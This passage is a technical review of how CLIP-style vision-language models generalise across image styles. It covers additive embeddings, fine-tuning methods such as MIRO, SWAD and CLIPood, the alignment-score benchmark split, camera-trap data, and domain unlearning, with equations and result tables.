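There is a simple arrangement of feature space that would make compositional generalisation work. Suppose every embedding is the sum of one vector for the object and one for the style. The position of a sketched penguin then follows from three things the model has already seen:

$$\mu_{\text{penguin,sketch}}=\mu_{\text{penguin,photo}}+\left(\mu_{\text{duck,sketch}}-\mu_{\text{duck,photo}}\right)$$

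This uses the common shift between styles to predict a missing combination. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) proved in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that if embeddings are additive in this way and the vectors are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier needs only two combinations for each value of each property. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations are enough for it to classify the other 80 correctly.

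Networks don't learn this structure easily. The researchers trained ResNet-50s on simple images with two labelled properties, such as the colour and identity of a digit, and left out some combinations. With three values per property, the networks were nearly perfect on the combinations they had seen, but their accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78% on new ones. Using four times as many images of the same combinations still left large gaps, while adding new combinations worked much better. Once the training data included more than three quarters of all combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets, and the embeddings became nearly additive.

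In between, when training included 25% to 75% of combinations, a classifier trained on a balanced set of every combination could read both properties almost perfectly from the features, but accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60% to 80%. A property can be fully readable from the features and still not transfer, as also happened, to a greater degree, with doodles.

The embeddings of pre-trained models are partly additive. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) measured the share of variation in embeddings that could be explained by a sum of separate vectors, counting only the directions relevant to the properties studied. The share was between 0.4 and 0.6 for CLIP, SigLIP and DINO (a family trained on images without text), compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for the random baseline. Models with a higher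 share were more accurate on new combinations.

The 2026 paper also proves that perfect compositional generalisation requires additive embeddings, with the directions for different properties at right angles. The proof assumes that a classifier's probabilities stay exactly the same whichever permitted set of combinations it trains on, a much stronger condition than getting every label right. In the four-image example, class directions 37 degrees apart still gave the right animal every time. The tests mostly used computer-generated images that varied in properties such as shape, position and background, so they provide little evidence of how well sketches and photographs would fit the pattern.

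Two studies of CLIP models trained on web data reach conclusions that seem to conflict about new combinations of objects. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched two standard sets of captioned photographs for groups of objects that never appeared together in a model's training data. The models matched captions to the right photographs about as well for these groups as for familiar ones. Their success depended on how often each individual object appeared in the training data, and was limited by the rarest object in the group.

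Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, generated 200,000 pictures that each contained an ImageNet object and a second object. They scored each pair by its pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

which is positive if the two words share a caption more often than chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 14 points more accurate on the 5% of pictures with the highest scores than on the 5% with the lowest. The largest of four models had nearly the same gap as the smallest, 13.4 points against 14.8. An image generator might simply draw strange pairs badly, but Qu and Xie also found a gap of 10 points when they pasted small pictures of other objects onto real photographs.

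The difference between the tasks probably explains most of the disagreement. Recognising either the dog or the surfboard helps a model considerably in finding a photograph of both, especially since Wiedemer and colleagues mainly counted a search as successful if the right photograph was among the top ten. In Qu and Xie's test, only one name is correct, and when a broom is next to something unexpected, the model has to choose "broom" over all the objects that usually appear beside that thing. Naming a sketched penguin is much the same, because the model has to choose "penguin" over the objects that usually appear in pencil. If this comparison holds, we should expect web-scale models to recognise rare pairs of style and object less often than common ones, but still to recognise some of them.

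Recent work outside the usual benchmarks also finds partial success. *MicroCLIP* (October 2026) describes a contrastive image-text model for microscopy. The model identified 98.5% of images with familiar pairings of cell structure and cell type, and 67.7% of those with new pairings. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (November 2026), a study of image generators, the number of different combinations in training mattered more than the number of images, as it had for Uselis and colleagues' classifiers.

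Nobody seems to have run the equivalent of the penguin experiment on hundreds of millions of images. Wiedemer and colleagues left style out because their tools for finding objects in training images can't label it reliably. Kempf and colleagues propose sorting LAION by style by extending the classifiers that Mayilvahanan and colleagues built to divide natural images from renditions, but they didn't have the computing power to train models on the sorted images.

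## What fine-tuning for domain generalisation adds

Domain generalisation researchers now usually fine-tune CLIP on labelled images from the source domains. The target domain is new only to the fine-tuning stage, because CLIP's web data already contains images from that domain. Teterwak and colleagues even found exact copies of some benchmark images in LAION-400M.

Ordinary fine-tuning can make CLIP worse at domain generalisation. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*, fine-tuned CLIP this way on five DomainBed datasets: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and TerraIncognita (photographs from wildlife cameras). Average accuracy on the held-out domains was 61.1%, compared with 64.2% for a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and about 70% for CLIP with no fine-tuning. Newer methods therefore focus less on making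 the source domains look alike and more on learning the task without damaging CLIP's existing features.

### Staying close to the original features

The method that Cha and colleagues proposed is called MIRO, short for mutual information regularisation with oracle. The oracle is an imaginary model whose features work in every domain, and MIRO uses the original pre-trained model as a stand-in for it. The program keeps a frozen copy of that model and runs every source image through both the copy and the model it is fine-tuning. It then compares their features at several depths. If $z^0_i$ is a feature in the frozen copy and $z_i$ is the same feature in the fine-tuned model, the loss for one image is

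$$\mathcal{L}=\text{classification loss}+\lambda\sum_i\left[\log\sigma_i^2+\frac{(z^0_i-z_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

Training also adjusts each $\sigma_i^2$, which controls how freely feature $i$ can move. Its best value is the feature's average squared change, which makes the bracket average to 1 plus the logarithm of that value. Doubling a feature's movement then adds $\log 4$, about 1.4, whether the feature moves from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 1 to 2. The penalty therefore strongly restricts features that have barely moved, but lets a few that the task needs move a long way.

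MIRO raised CLIP's average from 61.1% to 73.7% but added less than two points with the ImageNet ResNet-50, so staying close to the original model helps most when that model is already good.

### Averaging the weights

A second family of methods averages the model's weights over many training steps and uses the average as the final model. In SWAD (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021), averaging starts when the loss on held-out source images first stops falling and ends when that loss starts to climb. SWAD raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on the five datasets from 63.3% to 66.9%.

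Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, use a simpler rule that later papers call model parameter averaging (MPA). It starts at a step $t_0$ near the beginning of fine-tuning and includes every step after that:

$$\hat\theta_t=\frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\sum_{s=t_0}^{t}\theta_s$$

Here $\theta_s$ denotes all the weights at step $s$. The researchers noticed that accuracy on an unseen domain swings widely during training even when accuracy on the source domains is steady. On TerraIncognita, the rank correlation between the two within a run was 0.03 to 0.30, depending on the held-out camera location. Averaging the weights raised it to between 0.52 and 0.90. This makes source accuracy a much better guide to when to stop training, which eases the model-selection problem that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raised. Source accuracy was still a poor guide for choosing between separate runs.

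Averaging the weights from different training steps may help because the averaged model behaves like an ensemble. If the weights are close together, each model's output varies roughly linearly with its weights, so averaging the weights gives nearly the same output as averaging the models' outputs. This provides much of the benefit of an ensemble while running only one network.

### CLIPood

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPood*, combine weight averaging with a loss based on CLIP's text embeddings. They freeze the text encoder and fine-tune only the image encoder, and the model labels images as in zero-shot classification. For an image embedding $u$ with correct class $y$ and class texts $w_c$, the loss is

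$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(u\cdot w_y/\tau)}{\sum_c\exp\big((u\cdot w_c+\lambda(1-w_y\cdot w_c))/\tau\big)}$$

with all embeddings scaled to length 1, $\lambda=0.3$ and $\tau=0.01$. The added term gives each wrong class a head start that grows with its distance in meaning from the right one. Suppose the text for "dog" has a similarity of 0.9 with "wolf" and 0.7 with "car". The loss then adds 0.03 to a dog image's similarity with "wolf" and 0.09 to its similarity with "car". A dog can stay fairly close to the wolves, but fine-tuning pushes it well away from the cars. This preserves relations between classes that CLIP learned from captions and that a few thousand labelled images might otherwise disturb.

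CLIPood averages the model's parameters over the course of training. It gives the most weight to the start and end, because the early models are close to the original CLIP and the late ones have learned the task. With the published settings, the first and last tenths of the steps each supply about 20% of the total weight.

The table gives the accuracies in per cent that Shu and colleagues report for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP.

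| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 96.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 33.4 | 57.5 | 70.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.1 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 76.7 |
| MIRO | 95.6 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| CLIPood | 97.3 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 60.4 | 63.5 | 78.6 |

CLIPood's average is 8.4 points above zero-shot CLIP, but 5.4 of those points come from TerraIncognita, where the style doesn't change. The average gain on the other four datasets is just under four points.

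Ordinary fine-tuning scores 76.7% here, over 15 points more than in the MIRO study. Shu and colleagues set the classifier's starting weights to CLIP's text embeddings and used a very low learning rate, and either choice may explain the difference. That difference is far larger than CLIPood's two-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning. As in 2020, the specialised methods lose most of their apparent advantage when the baseline is well tuned, and they lose all of it on TerraIncognita.

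### Learning prompts

Prompt methods replace the hand-written "a photo of a" with vectors that training can adjust. In *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance*, Li, Min and colleagues (2025) learn a separate prompt for each source domain and then combine them. Their method, GuiDG, works as follows:

1. Freeze both of CLIP's encoders. For each source domain, put 16 adjustable vectors in front of the class names and train them on that domain's images.
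2. Freeze the prompts. Train a small attention module that compares an image with each domain's prompts and gives every prompt a weight, and fine-tune the image encoder at the same time.
3. For a test image, classify with each prompt and average the class scores using the module's weights.

If cartoons are the target, for example, the module might give most of the weight to the sketch and painting prompts and very little to the photo prompt. Li and colleagues tested GuiDG with several ways of fine-tuning the image encoder, including CLIPood's. Over the same five datasets, their results average 70.1% for zero-shot CLIP, 78.3% for CLIPood and 78.7% for CLIPood with GuiDG. CLIPood alone therefore achieves nearly all of the gain over zero-shot CLIP, and adding the prompts did not improve results on PACS or DomainNet.

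In *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) describe a method that uses no source images. It first uses the text encoder to learn a set of artificial style words whose embeddings differ as much as possible. For each test image, it picks the style word that fits best and makes several altered copies of the image, such as crops. It keeps the copies with the most confident predictions, adjusts the style word to make their average prediction more certain, then labels the image. It discards the adjusted word before the next image.

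With ViT-B/16, this raised average accuracy on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet from 79.6% to 82.0%. CLIPood reaches 83.2% on those four, so this method achieves more than half of CLIPood's improvement over zero-shot CLIP without any labelled source images. With the larger ViT-L/14, accuracy rose only 0.3 points, from 83.0% to 83.3%, while an older prompt method reached 84.1%. Classifying an image also takes about 28 times as long as with plain CLIP.

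Chen and colleagues used between 2 and 50 style words depending on the dataset, apparently choosing the number by comparing accuracy on the test images. That would be oracle selection in DomainBed's terms, so the gain of 2.4 points may be somewhat overstated. They didn't test on TerraIncognita, where making predictions more certain may help little because it can also reinforce a wrong guess.

### The alignment score

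If a method with no source images can do this well, most of the fine-tuned models' accuracy may come from CLIP's pre-training. Teterwak and colleagues tested this by trying to predict, before fine-tuning, which target images a fine-tuned model would classify correctly.

Their predictor is the alignment score, the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the embedding of its correct label text, such as "a photo of a dog". They computed it with an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M, then fine-tuned the same model. They compared the score with another predictor, the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues had linked to zero-shot accuracy in 2023.

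The researchers grouped the target images by nearest-neighbour similarity and, separately, by alignment score, then measured a fine-tuned model's accuracy in each group. Accuracy differed only modestly between the similarity groups, but it ranged from almost zero in the lowest alignment groups to nearly perfect in the highest. They also split the images at a neighbour similarity of 0.86. Accuracy averaged 76.2% above this threshold and 69.9% below it, although on VLCS it was slightly higher below.

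The comparison unfairly favours the alignment score, which is computed using the correct label, over nearest-neighbour similarity, which uses only the images. A photograph of a fork may have a near-copy on the web whose caption mentions a birthday dinner but no fork, and that copy would have taught CLIP little about forks. A fairer comparison would use similarity to the nearest training image whose caption names the right object. The result still shows that similar images in the training data aren't enough, and that what CLIP learned from them matters too.

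### Splitting the benchmark

Teterwak and colleagues used the alignment score to divide the five datasets into two parts, with three cut-offs:

- **Below 0.15**, they discarded the image, because too many labels were wrong.
- **From 0.15 to 0.21**, they called the image poorly aligned.
- **From 0.21 to 0.4**, they called it well aligned.
- **Above 0.4**, they discarded it, because such images often contain the label as written text, which CLIP can read.

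They chose 0.21 because accuracy begins to rise steeply around that value, but describe the choice as somewhat subjective. The parts can differ greatly in size. On PACS, about 8,600 images are well aligned and about 1,100 are poorly aligned.

The lower cut-off removes mislabelled images, but also many hard images with correct labels. In a sample of DomainNet images scoring between 0.10 and 0.15, only a third had wrong labels. Among the images the researchers kept with scores between 0.15 and 0.20, 11% of DomainNet labels and 23% of TerraIncognita labels were still wrong. These errors lower every model's score on the poorly aligned part.

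Poor alignment is often unrelated to style. DomainNet's clipart, for example, is mostly well aligned. An automated comparison of well-aligned and poorly aligned images found that the poorly aligned ones tend to contain other things that compete with the labelled object, such as a historic building behind a car. The objects also tend to be smaller in poorly aligned images, except on TerraIncognita.

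The table shows accuracies in per cent for zero-shot OpenCLIP, CLIPood and a model fine-tuned on images from all domains, including the target. The last row is the average of the four datasets other than TerraIncognita.

| Dataset | Well aligned: zero-shot | CLIPood | Target-trained | Poorly aligned: zero-shot | CLIPood | Target-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 74.9 | 78.9 | 81.6 | 26.3 | 33.9 | 48.8 |
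| Office-Home | 88.9 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 48.1 | 63.9 | 61.9 |
| PACS | 98.5 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 81.4 | 87.2 | 92.9 |
| VLCS | 95.9 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 92.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 36.8 | 63.5 | 93.4 | 4.5 | 19.9 | 83.2 |
| Average of five | 79.0 | 84.7 | 91.0 | 48.1 | 57.1 | 75.8 |
| Average without TerraIncognita | 89.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 59.0 | 66.4 | 74.0 |

CLIPood scores 84.7% on well-aligned images and 57.1% on poorly aligned ones. A combination of the older methods MIRO and MPA does about as well, with 84.1% and 57.2%. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly rely on pre-trained features and largely fail to learn new ones that generalise.

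### Does fine-tuning only exploit pre-training?

The drop from 84.7% to 57.1% is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the split uses the starting model's own scores. When an image has low similarity to its correct label, another label often scores higher, so the poorly aligned part is harder by construction. Zero-shot OpenCLIP gets only 4.5% of the poorly aligned TerraIncognita images right, compared with about 10% for random guessing among the ten classes, so this part consists mostly of the model's mistakes.

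Some of these images are also hard for other models. The target-trained model's accuracy falls by 15 points between the two parts. Teterwak and colleagues also fine-tuned DINOv2 using MIRO and MPA. It scored 87.4% on the well-aligned part of Office-Home and 58.9% on the poorly aligned part, compared with 90.7% and 60.0% for OpenCLIP. DINOv2 never learned to match images with texts, so a failure to match them can't explain why it struggles with the same images. The researchers suggest that both models trained on similar web data. Wrong labels, clutter and small objects are another likely reason.

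A better measure is how far CLIPood falls short of the target-trained model on each part. Over all five datasets, the shortfall is 6.3 points on well-aligned images and 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. But TerraIncognita contributes most of both. Without it, the shortfall on well-aligned images is

$$\frac{81.6+88.5+97.8+93.8}{4}-\frac{78.9+90.9+97.7+92.5}{4}\approx 90.4-90.0=0.4$$

and on poorly aligned images it is

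$$\frac{48.8+61.9+92.9+92.4}{4}-\frac{33.9+63.9+87.2+80.7}{4}\approx 74.0-66.4=7.6$$

On the well-aligned images of these four datasets, then, seeing the target domain adds almost nothing further. Fine-tuning also had little to add, since zero-shot OpenCLIP already averages 89.6%. On the poorly aligned images, CLIPood improves on zero-shot OpenCLIP by 7.4 points, which closes about half the gap to the target-trained model. Fine-tuning on other domains therefore helps most where pre-training left the most room for improvement.

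However, target-trained accuracy isn't a strict upper limit. CLIPood exceeds it on both parts of Office-Home, perhaps because the target-trained model lost some of CLIP's original features during fine-tuning.

The individual errors on PACS follow the same pattern. Among well-aligned images, CLIPood corrected 70 of zero-shot OpenCLIP's 211 mistakes but introduced 179 new ones, so fine-tuning increased the total number of errors. Among poorly aligned images, it corrected 62 of 160 mistakes and introduced only 15.

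There is still good evidence that most of the accuracy comes from pre-training. A ResNet-50 that Teterwak and colleagues trained from scratch on the source domains with MPA averaged 28.0% on the five datasets, while CLIP fine-tuned with MPA averaged 73.6%. The two networks have different designs, but that is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap.

Son and colleagues tried to make DomainNet images unfamiliar to CLIP. They altered the model until it could no longer distinguish these images from random noise, then fine-tuned a small share of its parameters. The fine-tuning improved accuracy on moderately unfamiliar test sets but reduced it on the most unfamiliar ones. This result supports the idea that fine-tuning needs good features to build on, although a model altered this way may not behave like one that never saw the images.

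These accuracies don't show whether fine-tuning creates new features or makes better use of old ones. For instance, if CLIPood stops labelling doodles "squiggle", it may only have corrected a bias towards that word. Fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's frozen features, using the same source images, could distinguish the two. If the classifier corrected the same mistakes, CLIP already had the necessary features before fine-tuning.

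### When the place changes instead of the style

TerraIncognita comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who collected photographs from fixed wildlife cameras, triggered by heat or motion, at 20 locations in the American Southwest. DomainBed uses 24,788 images of ten classes from four of these locations and treats each location as a domain. All the images are photographs, and many species appear at several locations.

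The animals are often hard to see. Beery and colleagues list six problems: bad lighting, motion blur, small or distant animals, bushes and rocks in the way, camouflage, and animals so close that only part of the body is visible. *WildIng*, a 2026 method for recognising wildlife in new regions, still treats these conditions as a serious challenge. When one frame is too difficult, biologists often identify the animal by looking at the frames before and after it, but a classifier usually gets only the one frame.

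Someone who sketches a coyote normally puts it in the middle of the page and draws the parts that make it recognisable, whereas a night-time photograph may show a grey flank at the edge of the frame. CLIP can therefore recognise a coyote in several artistic styles and still miss one in a photograph like this. Zero-shot CLIP gets 96.2% right on the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS, but only 33.4% on the camera-trap photographs in TerraIncognita.

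Poor visibility can't be the whole explanation, because models do much better on images from cameras they were trained on. Beery and colleagues trained a network on images from ten locations. It mislabelled 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from nine others. The overall mix of species was similar, so differences in species are unlikely to explain the increase. Cropping the images to the animals, which removed most of the background, reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. Much of the difficulty evidently comes from finding the animal against its background, but the error rate in the cropped images was still more than twice as high at new locations.

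The target-trained model's 92.4% on TerraIncognita may overstate what training on the target camera can achieve. These cameras take bursts of up to five frames, about a second apart. If the random split put frames from one burst in both the training and test sets, the model could recognise a test image from a nearly identical training image. Beery and colleagues avoided this by training and testing on different days, and found a gap of 22 points between familiar and new locations. CLIPood trails the target-trained model by 34 points, and part of that larger gap may come from the random split.

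Fine-tuning still helps more here than on any of the style datasets, raising accuracy from 33.4% to about 60% with images from only three other cameras. Those images show what animals look like at night and at close range, which CLIP's web photographs probably seldom do. They can't show the background at a new camera. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) reports that accuracy falls substantially over time even at a single fixed camera, as the seasons, vegetation and passing animals change.

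## Making a model fail on one style only

Fine-tuning for domain generalisation is meant to make CLIP recognise objects in more styles, but for some uses Kawamura and colleagues want it to recognise them in fewer. In their example, a self-driving car passes an advertisement with an illustrated car on it. If the vision system mistakes the illustration for a real car, the vehicle may react to something that isn't there, which could cause a serious accident, according to Tokyo University of Science's press release *Approximate Domain Unlearning* (2025). Making the model forget cars altogether would be far more dangerous, so the researchers want it to keep recognising real cars and fail on illustrated ones. Domain unlearning means changing a trained model in this way, so that it fails to recognise objects in a forget domain but still recognises them in the retain domains.

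Most work on machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of certain training data, ideally so that the model matches one retrained without them. That would not be enough to make a model fail on one style only. Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, trained a small classifier on 26 DomainNet classes in four styles, then retrained it without any sketches of tigers. The retrained model still recognised 80% of sketched tigers, presumably because it had learned about tigers from photographs, paintings and clipart. For scissors, the figure was 45%. A developer who wants a model to fail on sketches therefore can't rely on leaving them out of its training, and has to train it to fail on them.

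### The advertisement argument

People recognise cars on billboards without braking for them, yet the argument assumes that a system which recognises an illustrated car as "car" has mistaken it for a real one. A driving system also needs an object's position, distance and motion, none of which a CLIP label provides. A vehicle that brakes because of a label alone has other faults besides the label. Kawamura and colleagues present the accident as a possibility and cite no case of it.

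Many car advertisements use photographs, and a model that has forgotten illustrations would still recognise the cars in them. The handbook that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used for labelling web images counts realistic book and film covers as natural images, and a photographic billboard would presumably count as natural too. A driving system also has to understand some drawings, such as the bicycle painted on a cycle lane, and it must still recognise a real van that has a cartoon on its side.

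Failure may also be unsafe. Zero-shot classification always returns the most similar label on the list, so a model that no longer labels an illustrated car as a car may label it as a pedestrian instead. A system could ignore low-confidence labels, but it could then ignore a real car too. Failing to recognise a real car is usually much worse than reacting to a drawn one, so even a small loss of accuracy on real cars could outweigh the benefit of ignoring drawn ones.

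A simpler remedy is to leave the model's recognition unchanged and add a detector that rejects drawings. The system would then recognise a drawn car as a car and also detect that it was a drawing. Small classifiers can identify style from CLIP's frozen features, so such a detector should be feasible. Whether it is the better choice depends on how well unlearning works.

### Why a readable style isn't enough

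CLIP's features distinguish domains, but photographs and sketches share class directions, which are an obstacle to domain unlearning. Kawamura and colleagues attribute the difficulty of domain unlearning to overlapping domains. Tokyo University of Science overstates the overlap when it says that the model's domains cannot be distinguished.

In the four-image example, the dogs are at (1, ±0.3) and the cats at (−1, ±0.3), and the second number is positive for photos. A linear read-out gives an image $(x_1,x_2)$ the score

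$$s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$$

and answers "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. A score of zero leaves it undecided. To get both photos right, it needs

$$w_1+0.3w_2+b>0\quad\text{and}\quad -w_1+0.3w_2+b<0$$

Subtracting the cat's score from the dog's gives $2w_1>0$. To get both sketches wrong or leave them undecided, it needs

$$w_1-0.3w_2+b\le 0\quad\text{and}\quad -w_1-0.3w_2+b\ge 0$$

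and the same subtraction gives $2w_1\le 0$. No value of $w_1$ satisfies both conditions, so no linear read-out can do the job. The terms with $w_2$ and $b$ cancelled out, which means that moving the styles further apart doesn't help. The result would be the same with the photos at 300 and the sketches at −300.

A linear read-out can still fail on sketches by giving them all the same label. With $w_1=1$, $w_2=5$ and $b=-1$, the dog photo scores 1.5 and the cat photo −0.5, so both are labelled correctly. The dog sketch scores −1.5 and the cat sketch −3.5, so both are labelled "cat". Accuracy on the sketches is then 50%, no better than guessing, and with 65 equally common classes it would be about 1.5%. CLIP already does something similar when it labels doodles "squiggle". But the dog sketch still scores 2 points higher than the cat sketch, the same difference as between the photos, so anyone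 who could see the scores could recover the correct labels by moving the threshold for sketches.

Real features are less restrictive, because they have hundreds of dimensions and the class directions only partly coincide. Suppose a third number records fur texture, and is 0.5 for the dog photo, −0.5 for the cat photo and 0 for both sketches. A read-out that uses only this number classifies both photos correctly but cannot classify the sketches. Zeng and colleagues' probes lost accuracy when the style changed, which suggests that CLIP has features that separate classes mainly in photographs. A read-out in this example could also classify the sketches but not the photos, but this is more delicate because it takes a weight of 1 on the first number and −2 on the third to make outline and texture cancel exactly in the photos.

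The encoder is also nonlinear, so it could multiply the first number by $x_2+0.3$, which would put the photos at 0.6 and −0.6 and both sketches at 0. This works only because the style can be read from $x_2$. Shared directions are therefore a strict obstacle for methods that change only the final read-out, but a weaker one for methods that change the encoder.

Methods that remove a class without regard to style remove it from every style. In *Selective, Controlled and Domain-Agnostic Unlearning in Pretrained CLIP*, Mishra, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, ZSL-CLIP, which adjusts CLIP's final projection using only class names. On the 20 DomainNet classes it was meant to remove, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 7.1% on real images, from 96.0% to 12.2% on clipart and from 87.8% to 15.8% on sketches. When Ahmed and colleagues trained their small classifier to get sketched tigers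 wrong, without also training it to preserve anything else, it got every tiger wrong in the other three styles too.

These experiments confirm that the styles share a read-out, and that damage to it spreads across styles unless something in the training prevents it. They provide little evidence about how the images themselves are arranged in feature space. Zero-shot classification compares every style with the same text embedding, so removing the direction of the text "tiger" lowers the score of all tigers, wherever they are in that space. Ahmed and colleagues' classifier also stores a single vector for each class name.

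### Kawamura and colleagues' method

Kawamura and colleagues freeze CLIP's weights and train prompts, which are extra vectors that the image encoder processes alongside the patches of the picture. They use eight prompts in each of the encoder's first nine layers. The simplest version of the method trains these with two losses. For an image $x$ from a retain domain with correct class $y$, and an image from a forget domain, respectively, these are

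$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=-\log p(y\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p(c\mid x)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $p(c\mid x)$ is CLIP's probability for class $c$. The retain loss is ordinary classification training. The forget loss is lowest when every class has the same probability. With two classes, a confident answer of 0.998 and 0.002 has a forget loss of 3.1, and an even split has 0.69. The loss therefore asks the model to be undecided about each drawing, which is harder than giving all drawings the same wrong label. It doesn't use the correct class of the forget image.

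The full method adds three components:

1. **A domain classifier.** The cross-entropy loss of this single-layer network, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$, trains the prompts as well as the classifier, so the prompts learn to make the domain easier to predict.
2. **A discrepancy term.** The program averages the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) over every pair of domains, and training maximises it to push the domains apart.
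3. **Prompts generated for each image.** In one of the encoder's intermediate layers, an attention module compares each learned prompt $q$ with the features $z_1,\dots,z_n$ of the image's patches and produces a new prompt for the next layer. In the standard form of attention, this is

$$q'=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_jVz_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{\exp(Qq\cdot Kz_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_{k}\exp(Qq\cdot Kz_k/\sqrt{m})}$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices and $m$ is the length of the vectors $Qq$ and $Kz_j$. The weight $a_j$ is large for patches that match what the prompt looks for, so the new prompt depends on the picture. Kawamura and colleagues added this module because styles vary within a domain. Office-Home's art domain, for instance, includes images that look like sketches, cartoons or a mixture of photograph and painting.

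The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+30\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}-10\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$$

The domain terms push all the domains apart, including pairs that the model should treat alike. Four domains form six pairs, and if there is one forget domain, only three of those pairs include it. When art is the forget domain, separating clipart from product photographs still lowers the loss.

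### What the method achieves

The main experiments use CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder and eight labelled samples per domain. This presumably means eight per class in each domain, as in the earlier few-shot studies the researchers follow, which would be about 2,000 images for Office-Home. The researchers train for 50 epochs and average the results over three runs and every choice of forget domain.

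They report accuracy on the retain domains, error on the forget domains, and a combined score, the harmonic mean of the two. With retain accuracy $R$ and forget error $E$,

$$H=\frac{2RE}{R+E}$$

A low $R$ or a low $E$ pulls the score down. For a model that has learned nothing about which domain to forget, $R$ and $E$ add up to 100 when averaged over all choices of a single forget domain, because each domain is the forget domain once and a retained domain otherwise. Such a model can't score above 50, which makes 50 a useful reference point. Untouched CLIP scores about 38 on Office-Home, where it gets 74.3% of the images right and 25.7% wrong.

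The table shows what each component adds on Office-Home with one forget domain.

| Version | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget error (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain and forget losses only | 79.96 | 39.88 | 52.59 |
| With per-image prompts | 83.55 | 44.05 | 56.41 |
| With both domain terms | 74.51 | 51.72 | 60.82 |
| With per-image prompts and domain classifier | 82.97 | 53.62 | 64.01 |
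| With per-image prompts and discrepancy | 82.41 | 59.47 | 68.62 |
| Full method | 77.93 | 64.34 | 69.96 |

The full method raises forget error by 24 points over the plain losses and lowers retain accuracy by two. Most of the benefit comes from combining the per-image prompts with the discrepancy term. Adding the domain classifier to those two raises forget error by five points but lowers retain accuracy by more than four. With three forget domains, however, the discrepancy term without the classifier lowers the combined score from 70.60 to 66.76, while the two together raise it to 75.89.

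A forget error of 64.34% means that the model still recognises 35.66% of the images it was supposed to forget. Unlearning removed roughly half of CLIP's original accuracy in the forget domain, but the model still does far better than guessing among 65 classes, which would give about 1.5%. The result varies a lot by domain. Accuracy fell to 15.1% when the forget domain was clipart, but only from 81.3% to 55.5% when it was real-world photographs.

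They suggest that real-world photographs are harder to forget because CLIP's training data consisted mostly of photographs. Forgetting Office-Home's product images, which are also photographs, worked fairly well. Accuracy on them fell from 80.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on real-world photographs fell by less than four points. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that real-world photographs were hard to forget because the model had to keep the product images. Similar styles aren't always hard to separate. On Mini DomainNet, forgetting sketches reduced accuracy on them from 72.5% to 20.6%, while accuracy on clipart and paintings fell by less than two points.

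The retain and forget losses work against each other, as one would expect if the domains share class directions. With the retain loss alone, accuracy on the forget domain rose from 74.3% to 83.1%, though training used no images from it. This is ordinary domain generalisation, which here works against the goal of forgetting. With the forget loss alone, accuracy fell to 2.6% in the forget domain and 2.8% in the others. Nothing in that run protected the other domains, so the result doesn't prove that protecting them is impossible.

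The same ablation has a row for the domain terms alone, with a retain accuracy of 74.51% and a forget error of 51.72%. These add up to 126%, which shouldn't be possible for a model that never learned which domain to forget. They are also identical to the results for both domain terms in the table above, which presumably still included the retain and forget losses. The row is probably mislabelled, so it shouldn't count as evidence that separating domains is enough to make a model forget one of them.

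### Is entanglement the barrier?

Kawamura and colleagues also tested existing methods with the same retain and forget losses. One of these, LP++, is a linear probe, so it changes only the read-out and not the encoder. With two forget domains on Office-Home, its forget error was 19.0%, lower than the 25.7% of unmodified CLIP, so training had made it better at recognising objects in the domains it was meant to forget. This is expected for a linear read-out, given the argument about shared directions. Black-Box Forgetting, a method for removing classes from image-text models, did no better, with an error of 19.7% for one forget domain.

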